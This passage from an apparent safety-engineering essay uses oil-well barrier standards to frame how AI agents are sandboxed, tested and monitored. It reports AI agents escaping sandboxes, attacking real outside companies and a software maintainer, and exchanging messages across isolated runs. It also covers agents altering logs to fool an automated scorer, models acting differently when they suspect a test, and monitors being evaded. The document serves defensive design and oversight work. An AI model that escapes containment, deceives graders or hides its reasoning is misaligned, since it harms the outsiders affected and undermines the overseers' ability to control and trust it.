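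Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The two diagnoses are compatible, because an open valve in a well does no harm without pressure behind it, and here the pressure was higher than Anthropic had assumed. A company that tests a sandbox only with a cooperative model or a few simple connection attempts is testing it at a lower pressure than it may have to withstand.

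### What Anthropic now asks of evaluators

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and said that it follows them too. They fit the rows of the well table fairly well, with some gaps:

| Row | Anthropic's practice | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A. Description | A hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model | A list of the parts that make up the boundary |
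| B. Function | No internet access by default | The specific effects that the sandbox has to stop |
| C. Design | Access keys stay outside the sandbox | The greatest load to design for, such as the strongest model and the longest run |
| D. Initial test | Isolation verified before every evaluation; a supervised escape test before a series of runs | A pass criterion, a minimum duration and a signed record |
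| E. Use | Scope stated as instructions; tasks that the model can actually solve | A rule for changes to the sandbox between runs |
| F. Monitoring | A live monitor of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, which alerts a person and ends the run | Repeated tests of the boundary during a long run |
| G. Failure modes | None, apart from a breach of scope by the model | Conditions under which the sandbox itself no longer counts as sound |

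The escape test is the closest match to a leak test. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This tests the barrier under a realistic load and in the direction a leak would take. People supervise closely, the internet is disconnected, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. The second sandbox is a good precaution because it can contain the model if the first one fails. At Macondo, the negative pressure test put the full load on the cement with only the blowout preventer behind it.

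Stating the scope as instructions means writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the boundary, and if the boundary has a hole, that claim is false just when accuracy matters most. The instruction stays valid either way, but its effect can be brief. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope into Mythos 5's transcript, the model stopped immediately in 90% of cases if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three more turns had followed. The instruction belongs in row E because it reduces the load on the sandbox. Making sure that the task has a solution also reduces that load, but neither measure makes the sandbox more secure.

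The most serious gap is row G, which is almost empty. The practices cover when to end a run because of something the model did, but they include no rule for when the monitor is down or someone has edited the network settings since the last check. The missing pass criterion in row D is nearly as important. Without one, "verified" could mean that an engineer glanced at a settings page, and evaluators might disagree about whether ten minutes without an escape is enough to pass an escape test. Anthropic says that it is still refining the guidance. Partners' systems differ, so a single set of numbers might not suit them all, but Anthropic could require each partner to set its own.

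### A table for the database agent's egress control

The database agent's egress control consists of the proxy and the network rule that makes the proxy the only way out of the sandbox. It is part of the primary barrier against copying customer data. The table below is a proposal with example numbers. The company should set the final numbers before the first test.

| Row | Requirement | Pass criterion |
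|---|---|---|
| A. Description | The proxy, its approved list and the network rule, all recorded in a signed configuration | The running configuration matches the signed one exactly, and an inventory finds one route out of the sandbox |
| B. Function | Stop data from reaching any destination or account that the company has not approved | No customer record, whole or partial, reaches an unapproved destination or account |
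| C. Design | The agent cannot alter the control, and the control blocks everything if it breaks down or is overloaded | The agent's credentials permit no changes to it; no connection succeeds with the proxy switched off; no unapproved connection succeeds at twice the highest traffic on record |
| D. Initial test | A scripted test of every known route, then a supervised escape test by the strongest model the company might use | No test record arrives at an unapproved receiver in 500 scripted attempts or in an escape test as long as the longest maintenance run; all control messages arrive |
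| E. Use | Every entry on the approved list names a destination, an account, an owner and an expiry date | All entries are complete, none is older than 90 days, and two people have approved each change |
| F. Monitoring | A harmless forbidden connection, attempted automatically from inside the sandbox | The proxy blocks it every five minutes, and an alarm reaches the engineer on duty within one minute if it gets through or the check does not run |
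| G. Failure modes | Any missed criterion above, any unexplained outgoing connection, or any change since the last full test | In a drill, the company cuts the agent off from the database within 60 seconds of the alarm |

The two parts of row D, a script and an escape test, correspond to the low-pressure and high-pressure leak tests. Both start inside the sandbox with the agent's own credentials and use invented customer records. The script tries each known route, including approved destinations with an account that isn't the company's. It runs first because it is quick and its failures are easy to diagnose. The escape test runs in a copy of the system with no live data or connection to the public internet, and uses test receivers in place of outside computers.

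A receiver that is switched off records no arrivals, so a leaking proxy could appear to pass the test. Before and after each test, an engineer therefore sends a control message to every receiver by a route known to work. If any control message fails to arrive, the test is void.

An engineer who did not build the proxy should sign the test record, which lists the configuration, the model, the routes, the duration and every attempt. After a failure, the company has to find and repair the cause before it tests again. Otherwise it could repeat the escape test until the model happened to find no way out. A pass covers only the routes tested and the effort put into testing them. Judging how far to trust the result beyond those limits is harder for software than for steel.

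The company's current proxy would fail the criteria before anyone ran the test script. It checks destinations but not accounts, so it can't perform the function in row B. The agent's cloud credentials may also let the agent rewrite the proxy's rules, which breaches row C. Under row G, either fault bars the agent from live customer data until the company fixes it.

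## What tests and proofs can establish about software and models

Suppose the company repairs its proxy and runs the test script, and no test record arrives in 500 attempts. How much this shows depends on what the company was checking and on the kind of evidence. A configuration check compares the running system's settings with the approved ones. A statistical test estimates a failure rate from a sample of trials. A mathematical proof shows that a property holds in every case covered by an exact description of the system.

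| What the company is checking | Configuration check | Statistical test | Mathematical proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule, such as the proxy's approved list | Shows that the rule in force is the one the company signed, but not that the rule is right | Finds holes among the routes it tries; repeating the same attempt adds almost nothing | Can show that the rule blocks every request outside a stated policy |
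| A trained classifier, such as a monitor | Shows which version is running and that actions pass through it | Estimates misses and false alarms on cases like those in the test | Can show that no action runs before the verdict, but not that the verdict is right |
| The agent's own disposition | Shows which model is running and with what instructions | Estimates how often the agent misbehaves in situations like those in the test | Can't predict what the agent will choose, but can cover everything it could choose |

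Evidence about how a model tends to behave comes almost entirely from statistical tests, because a model has no setting for "never delete live orders" that an engineer could inspect.

### How much a clean test shows

Let $p$ be the unknown chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

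$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a barrier has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 clean trials put the limit at 1%, and 30,000 put it at 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But if it were at that second limit, an agent that made 100 risky requests a night would get one past the barrier about every 100 nights. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean trials.

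According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), if a continuously running system has gone $n$ hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50–50 chance of running for another $n$ hours. Catastrophic failures in airliners have to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, which would take around 115,000 years to show by testing alone, so manufacturers also examine the design. If this makes them 95% confident that a system has no faults, $n$ hours without failure make another $10n$ likely.

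The leak test on a casing depends even more on prior knowledge. It is a single trial, and for $n = 1$ the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure probability, which is too high to be useful. The test is convincing because engineers understand steel and know that a sound pipe that holds 50 megapascals will also hold 40. With software, passing a harder test doesn't guarantee passing an easier one. A proxy may block an elaborate attempt to send data out but let a simple one through because someone mistyped a line.

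### Why the limit is unreliable for agents

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a statistical test is valid only if testers draw the trials at random from the situations the system will meet in use, reproduce its environment faithfully and judge every result correctly, and if the future resembles the past. Tests of AI agents tend to fail to meet several of these conditions.

*Correlated runs.* Suppose 30,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios with 300 runs each. If every run of a scenario ends the same way, the company has only 100 independent results, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.01%. For weaker correlation, a standard approximation for grouped samples gives the effective number of trials as

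$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.1 reduces 30,000 trials to about 970 and raises the limit to 0.3%, thirty times the original figure. Strong correlation does happen. In the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, all four runs of the exercise mistook the same real company for the fictional target.

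*Changed conditions.* Anthropic replayed that incident from the point where the model found the company. Opus 4.7 acted against the company's systems in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business was several years old made almost no difference (67%). A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. If every test had included that note, the tester would have missed that the model usually went ahead without it.

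*Adaptive pressure.* The bound describes trials drawn at random, so it does not cover an agent or attacker that searches for a gap.

The company's 500 scripted attempts therefore show only that the proxy blocks the routes in the script, and they don't justify a limit of 0.6%. If the script tries 25 routes 20 times each, it has tested 25 routes, and the repeats mostly check whether the proxy behaves consistently under load.

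### Published leak rates for model-level defences

A well crew can accept a safety valve that leaks slightly because the standard sets a maximum leak rate. The nearest equivalents for AI agents are the error rates developers publish, such as 0.1% for single planted instructions against Opus 4.7 and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

Repeated attempts alone are enough to explain why the second figure is so much higher. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. The published rate is lower, perhaps because some targets resist every attempt or because 0.1% is a rounded figure. A leak rate for a model therefore means little without the number of attempts.

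Claude Code's automatic mode uses a classifier to approve or deny actions in place of the user. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that the classifier caught about 83% of "overeager" actions, those that go beyond what the user wanted, and blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands. If the database agent ran 500 harmless commands a night, the classifier would block about two of them. It would also let through about one overeager action in six. If the outcomes were independent, an agent that made ten different overeager attempts would have an 84% chance of getting at least one through.

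Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later tested the same gate on transcripts of real incidents. The gate would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. These are shares of the models' actions in general, so they are not directly comparable with the 83%, but the 7% is still worrying. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, and the gate's instructions were not to block such exercises.

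In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped its attack after the gate blocked it, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. After three denials in a row, the gate prompts the user, which probably makes a long attack hard to carry out unnoticed.

The offline monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the rate rose to about 50%. But in the research model's incident, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model's reasoning described the harm. Hiding the reasoning would have made the monitor more likely to catch the first incident but less likely to catch the second, so no single miss rate describes this monitor.

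### Guards that contain no AI

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody understands the inner workings of trained models well enough to assure them as engineers assure flight software. They recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components, or guards, that check its behaviour as it runs.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no AI and engineers can assure the guard by conventional methods. One example is a drone that an AI flies inside a permitted block of airspace. Ordinary navigation software can detect when the drone is about to leave, and ordinary guidance software can turn it back. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to recognise pedestrians, which usually takes AI. They call this kind of system "unassuredly guarded". Using several different AI components may still improve its reliability,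 but they see no feasible way to confirm that the components fail independently.

The database agent needs both kinds of guard. Software with fixed rules can check which account will receive a file. Deciding whether 40,000 rows are duplicates may take judgement, and if a language model supplies it, the guard has the same problem as the agent. Where possible, the company should change the task so that a simple guard is enough, for example by requiring the agent to archive old rows instead of deleting them.

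### Proving that the framework enforces the boundary

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the software between a model and the outside world. They assume nothing about the model, representing it formally as a procedure with no contents that may return any action the software accepts. The proof must therefore hold whether the model is helpful, hostile, or malfunctioning.

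At each step, the software is in a state $s$ and receives an action $a$ from the model. It produces an event $e$ at the boundary, such as reading a file, or has no outside effect if it rejects the action. It then moves to a new state $s'$. The policy is a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ that every step must meet. The argument runs as follows:

1. In a simplified description of the software, every step meets the policy, whatever actions arrive.
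2. A more detailed description starts in a matching state, and each of its steps corresponds to a step in the simplified description with the same action.
3. Whenever two steps correspond and the simplified one meets the policy, the detailed one does too.

Moon and Varshney proved by induction that the detailed description meets the policy for every possible sequence of actions. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with tools that check proofs automatically, and compiled the verified code into Python that runs an agent.

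The system they verified is PocketFlow, a framework for building agents that is only about 100 lines long. Its verified interface has four kinds of action. The proof covers three properties:

- The agent reads files only inside a chosen workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It stops after a set number of steps.

Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. A more capable model can't invalidate the result, which is a great advantage over any measured rate of good behaviour.

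The proof relies on several unproven assumptions. The most important, "effect exclusivity", is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified code. If the agent can open a network connection some other way, the theorem doesn't apply to that connection. The company also has to trust the policy itself, the code that turns the model's text into actions, Dafny's checker and compiler, and the operating system and hardware underneath. To show that operating systems can be flawed, Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade and could give a program more privileges than it should have. They recommend using a sandbox as well.

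A proof can also succeed but establish nothing useful. Moon and Varshney tried their method on an agent that searches documents, but their template for safety properties had entries only for files and tool calls, not documents. When the AI that wrote the specification could see the agent's code, it left the list of tool calls empty. The requirement that every listed call be approved was then met because there were no calls to check. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification also passed three extra quality checks. An AI that could not see the code did better because it used the entry for tool calls to represent document reads.

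The guarantee also depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. Moon and Varshney point out that it fails if the framework offers a general shell, as the database agent's does. If "run a shell command" is an approved tool, a correct proof that the agent uses only approved tools is worthless, because a shell command could still delete live orders. The company would first have to replace the shell with specific operations, such as rebuilding an index, adding storage or archiving orders older than a set date. It could then try to prove that no sequence of these operations removes a live order unless a backup exists.

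Even then, the policy could be wrong. A proof that files go only to approved destinations would still have been valid during the upload from Claude Cowork, because the files went to an approved destination.

### Separately certified layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, want to cover more kinds of failure and accept weaker guarantees in return. They argue that one check can't establish that an agent is safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their example is a robot that a caregiver asks to visit patients in three rooms:

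- The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's wishes, the rules and ethical limits before the robot looks at its surroundings.
- The operational layer checks whether present conditions are ones in which the robot may act. It blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way in the room.
- The functional layer controls how the robot carries out the plan while it moves.

For the database agent, the layers might check that the planned update matches the engineer's request, that the backup is recent and the maintenance window is open, and that the number of changed rows stays within a limit while the update runs.

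Each layer has a contract, which states that if a certain assumption holds, the layer guarantees a certain property with a given probability. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. With $U$, $O$ and $F$ for the events that the three guarantees hold, the probability that all of them hold is

$$P(U, O, F) = P(U)\,P(O \mid U)\,P(F \mid U, O)$$

If engineers know only the separate probabilities, they can still use the lower bound

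$$P(U, O, F) \ge P(U) + P(O) + P(F) - 2$$

Three layers at 99% each give a combined figure of at least 97%. The combined figure is lower because each layer deals with a different danger and all three have to work. Bensalem and colleagues call the layers barriers, but in well engineering they would be elements of one barrier, like casing, cement and wellhead, and the calculation includes no second barrier.

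This position paper leaves open how to estimate the probabilities from runs whose steps depend on one another, how to weaken the contracts safely when conditions drift, and how to extend them to several agents working together. The first problem is the correlation that undermines the $3/n$ limit. Until someone solves it, a company that writes 99% in a contract will struggle to defend that figure.

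### Whether safety training can be a verified barrier

Training would be the most convenient barrier because it applies wherever the model is used. To verify it, a company would need a criterion, such as no more than one severely harmful action in 10,000 demanding runs, and a test in which the model behaves as it would in real use. Neither is currently achievable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

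Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour as severe as that in its incidents. The tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic then built a simulated version of such an exercise. Mythos 5 did severe harm in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. A run counted as severe if the model took even one action such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system.

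These rates may overestimate how often the models behave this way in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke them. In every run with severe harm, the model had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

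AISI's evidence comes from a July 2026 incident in one of its own hacking tests, which was run with internet access deliberately switched on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of AISI's 43 runs.

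In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, written for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack on the maintainer with simulated tools. The model continued from a summary of earlier work, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet it continued attacking in every run, even with all 16. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

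Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked after saying that an attack would harm real people, although for some of them the gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the researchers worded the question. A model's answers about what it would do are therefore poor evidence of how it tends to act, and a company that interviewed Mythos 5 about its limits could have received all the right answers.

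Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Four of the models also took part in Anthropic's tests, which included a separate set of coding tasks that nobody could complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox:

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted sandbox escape (Anthropic) | Malicious code sent to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
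|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 is the worst of the four in every column, so the improvement in later models does not depend on one test. But the rate for Mythos 5.1 ranges from zero to 33% across the tests. Some of that variation comes from differences in what each test counts, since faking an identity is enough for the first column but not the last. An acceptance criterion for training would have to specify the scenarios, the pressure on the model and the definition of harm, and a pass would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations.

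Two models outside the table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, never tried to deliver malicious code. If each had 300 runs, three per scenario, the upper limit on its rate of attempts would be 1% with independent runs and 3% if all the runs of a scenario went the same way. GPT-5.5's result is also less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because its reasoning when it held back was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's was mostly about the attack being harmful or out of scope. A model that stops because of practical obstacles may go ahead when the task is easier, and a more capable successor may overcome them.

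### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a well casing under a pressure test, a model may be able to distinguish a test from real work. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models mentioned it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test.

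The trend seems to be continuing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Reviewers using tools that read the model's internal activity found that it treated the situation as a test, and let that influence a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

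A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can make it cheat much less. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving models a task on which they could cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The post describes its results as very tentative, and the added line was unusually blunt.

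A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. The model may behave better than it would at work if it thinks its conduct is being tested, or worse if it thinks its targets are simulated. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89% of them it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Evaluators can't correct for these distortions without knowing their size, and more trials of the same kind would only measure the distorted rate more precisely.

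These results give the company no reason to start counting training as a barrier. AISI (2026) similarly requires the environment in its own tests to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The company can still measure how often the agent tests the proxy and the gate during ordinary, unstaged maintenance. If 300 nights pass without a forbidden attempt, the $3/n$ rule puts the upper limit on how often nights with such attempts occur at one in a hundred, provided that the nights are reasonably independent and the work stays the same. The count restarts when the company installs a new model.

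## Monitoring barrier status and stopping when one is lost

A barrier can develop a hole within days of passing its test. An engineer may add a destination to the proxy's list, or a supplier may update the sandbox software, while the signed test record still shows a pass. Corrosion and wear cause the same problem for well operators, so Standards Norway sets requirements for the whole time a barrier is in use.

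### Knowing the status of a barrier

The operator has to monitor everything relevant to preventing an uncontrolled flow and define how and how often the crew will check each barrier. Someone must also check and calibrate the instruments frequently, because a pressure gauge stuck at a normal reading would hide a leak.

Continuous monitoring isn't possible for every part. The safety valve inside a producing well normally stays open, and the only way to find out whether it still closes is to close it. Suppose such a part fails at an average rate $\lambda$ and the crew tests it at intervals of $\tau$. A failure is equally likely at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half an interval. If failures are rare, the share of time for which the part is broken without anyone knowing is about

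$$\frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

In Norway, these safety valves failed an average of 1.9% of their tests in 2025, according to Havtil, just inside the industry's norm of 2%. That percentage is roughly $\lambda\tau$, so the valves were probably out of order about 1% of the time. Results varied a lot between facilities, and 26 of the 85 were above the norm.

If the database agent's proxy develops one fault a year and the company tests it monthly, the proxy will have an undetected fault about 4% of the time. Checking every five minutes reduces that to about 0.0005%, but only for faults the check can detect. A check that tries one forbidden website won't reveal that the proxy has stopped checking accounts, so the company still has to repeat the full test.

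The operator should also define in advance when a barrier counts as impaired, meaning weaker but still acceptable. Elsewhere the standard recommends stopping work when a barrier is weakened, so these definitions in effect list the exceptions. Without them, a crew that is behind schedule could decide that whatever has just gone wrong is acceptable.

### Closing the well and restoring the barrier

Before work starts, the operator needs a written procedure for the crew to follow if the primary barrier fails. Usually the crew activates the secondary barrier, for example by closing the blowout preventer. Everyone involved has to know the procedure, and each drilling crew should practise it weekly, both while drilling and while moving pipe in or out of the hole.

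The crew may close a barrier in stages. During work through coiled tubing, seals around the tubing normally hold the pressure. If they leak, the crew closes a set of rams around the tubing. The last stage is the shear ram.

A shearing device can close the well even with equipment in the way, but it comes last because it destroys that equipment. The standard allows the crew to use it only in an emergency, when no other option is left. It also requires drawings that show the crew at all times where the pipe joints are relative to the shear ram, because joints are thicker than the rest of the pipe and a ram may be unable to cut through one.

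After closing the well, the crew must restore the primary barrier or establish an alternative before resuming work. The operator needs a plan for this too. To restore a mud column, for example, the crew needs to know the pump pressures at several slow flow rates, so it updates these figures regularly during drilling in case of a kick.

### Green, yellow, orange and red wells

Norwegian operators report the status of their wells in four colours. The system comes from guideline 117, Offshore Norge's *Recommended guidelines for Well Integrity* (2017), and works as follows:

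| Colour | Condition | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Both barriers are healthy, with at most minor issues | No repairs |
| Yellow | One barrier is degraded and the other is intact | The well is within the regulations and may keep operating |
| Orange | One barrier has failed and the other is intact, or a single failure could cause a leak to the surface | Repairs or other measures before normal operation, but rarely an urgent need for action |
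| Red | One barrier has failed and the other is degraded or unverified, or the well is leaking to the surface | Immediate action |

A well can return to green after a leak if the repair stops the leak completely. If the repair only reduces the leak to an acceptable rate, the well is yellow. A serious threat to both barriers at once, such as corrosion, keeps a well out of the green category even if nothing has leaked yet. If one barrier has failed and the other is damaged or unverified, the well is red.

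The colours do not measure risk directly. Offshore Norge notes that a high-rate gas well on a staffed platform and an underwater well for injecting water can each have only one barrier left yet pose very different risks. The guideline also excludes wells under construction.

The regulator uses the colours in its yearly review of risk in the Norwegian petroleum industry, which includes active wells. In a separate 2024 survey of 488 temporarily abandoned and inactive wells, Havtil (2024) counted 263 green, 192 yellow, 30 orange and 3 red. The survey excluded active wells, which numbered 2,218 according to *Updates from Havtil well intervention and integrity* (Perales, 2025).

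About 7% of the surveyed wells were therefore orange or red. Havtil's *Updated status for temporarily abandoned wells* gives 24 of 268 wells (9%) for 2020 and 17 of 227 (7%) for 2022. The number of orange or red wells nearly doubled by 2024, but their share hardly changed because the 2024 survey added inactive production wells, as Havtil's *Knowledge acquisition for temporarily plugged and abandoned wells* (2024) explains.

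Two of the three red wells had already been red in 2022, although red means a well needs immediate attention. A colour rating doesn't get a barrier repaired unless someone is required to act on it by a deadline.

### How OpenAI lost a barrier and restarted too soon

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about six weeks after other OpenAI agents first got through the same boundary. The agents ran in isolated containers with no direct internet access. To install software, they used an internal package service that could fetch files from outside. Many workloads shared this service and a single credential for it. The service was a common element because an agent that misused it could get past both the container and the network controls.

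OpenAI's technical report gives the following history:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw some of this activity around that time, but the service stayed in use |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking evaluation gained administrator rights over the service | None yet |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
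| 5 July | Responders investigated an outage of the service and found the compromise | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new workloads |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resumed | |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service | None until 19 July |
| 9 July | Agents broke into a customer's container at Modal, a cloud provider | |
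| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems | |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the evaluation | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked the Hugging Face breach to its own agents |

Under the principles of guideline 117, this environment was orange before anything went wrong, because a single flaw in the package service was enough to let an agent out. It turned red on 26 May.

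On 27 June, the responders' diagnosis was largely right. They found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but they had no rule that the run must stop after such a finding. In early July, the people in charge of incident response also didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen some of those messages in May. Statoil had a similar problem at Gullfaks C, where the staff who measured the rising pressure did not tell the drillers.

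The restart on 7 July was probably the most avoidable mistake. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but its report describes no test for other routes before the evaluations resumed. Agents got back on the internet within about a day, through a different flaw in the same service. A drilling crew would have had to restore and test the barrier before resuming work.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its data was affected. When the alert came two days later, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents took control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

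The earlier loss of the barrier may also have increased the pressure on it later. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the service. OpenAI found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for using infrastructure in unintended ways. The evaluation added to the pressure because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages.

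### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concludes that each security objective needs several independent controls that cover prevention, detection and mitigation. The company is also making it harder for a workload or a compromised service to change its own network boundary.

Its other main conclusion is that a company has to keep checking its barriers after establishing them. Systems change quickly, and several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap over a few weeks. OpenAI therefore plans to have its own models attack its research environments continuously and report what they find. It is also adding automatic probes and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

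OpenAI has a new rule for alerts like the one on 27 June. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying behaviour. If safety, security and research staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should now pause the activity, even if they have not confirmed that the alert is real. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

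Stopping the agents within an hour would have been fast enough in July, because more than 32 hours passed between their first contact with the internet and their first break-in at an outside company. But they later went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and more capable agents will probably be faster.

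OpenAI says it will also clarify who may make important decisions in an incident, including who approves restoration. The report doesn't name that person or role, so it is unclear who was responsible for the decision to restart on 7 July.

### Logs that an agent can alter

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

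Its most important finding for barrier status is that some agents altered the logs to show a different command from the one that had run. They did this so that an automated scorer would rate their solutions as honest. About 7% of the transcripts contained such altered entries.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. But Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts they received from OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement unless the two refer to different logs. All the alterations they found were small tests whose setup left visible traces. They could not rule out larger alterations, which might have been harder to detect.

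A log can't show whether a barrier is intact if the agent can alter it.

### When isolation hides the agent

Stronger isolation can make an agent harder to watch. Security software usually runs on each machine and records which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. If an agent works inside a virtual machine, security software on the real machine may detect only a single running program and miss most of what happens inside it.

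A sensor inside the virtual machine can detect more, but an agent that takes over the virtual machine can switch the sensor off or feed it false data. The sensor also needs a connection to send out its reports, which adds another opening in the boundary. Wells have the same problem with the thin control lines that run through a barrier to operate a valve. Under guideline 117, a line that leaks through a barrier can put the well in the yellow category.

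OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, and it is adding sensors on the host machines to detect unusual behaviour and attempts to gain privileges. This combination seems sensible, though host sensors show only part of what happens inside a virtual machine.

The database company should judge the status of its barriers mainly from records made outside the sandbox: the outer boundary's traffic log, the cloud provider's record of account changes and the database's list of queries. A sensor inside the sandbox would still help engineers work out what the agent was trying to do. The sensor should be able to send reports but not receive commands, and its credentials should give access to nothing else.

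### Reasoning that reveals less

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of the best evidence has come from the reasoning that models write down as they work. In March 2026 the outlook for this evidence was fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide a plan.

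By December the trend looked worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, wrote for AISI that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from AISI's tests:

- *Unwritten reasoning.* Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.
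- *Control over the text.* Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.
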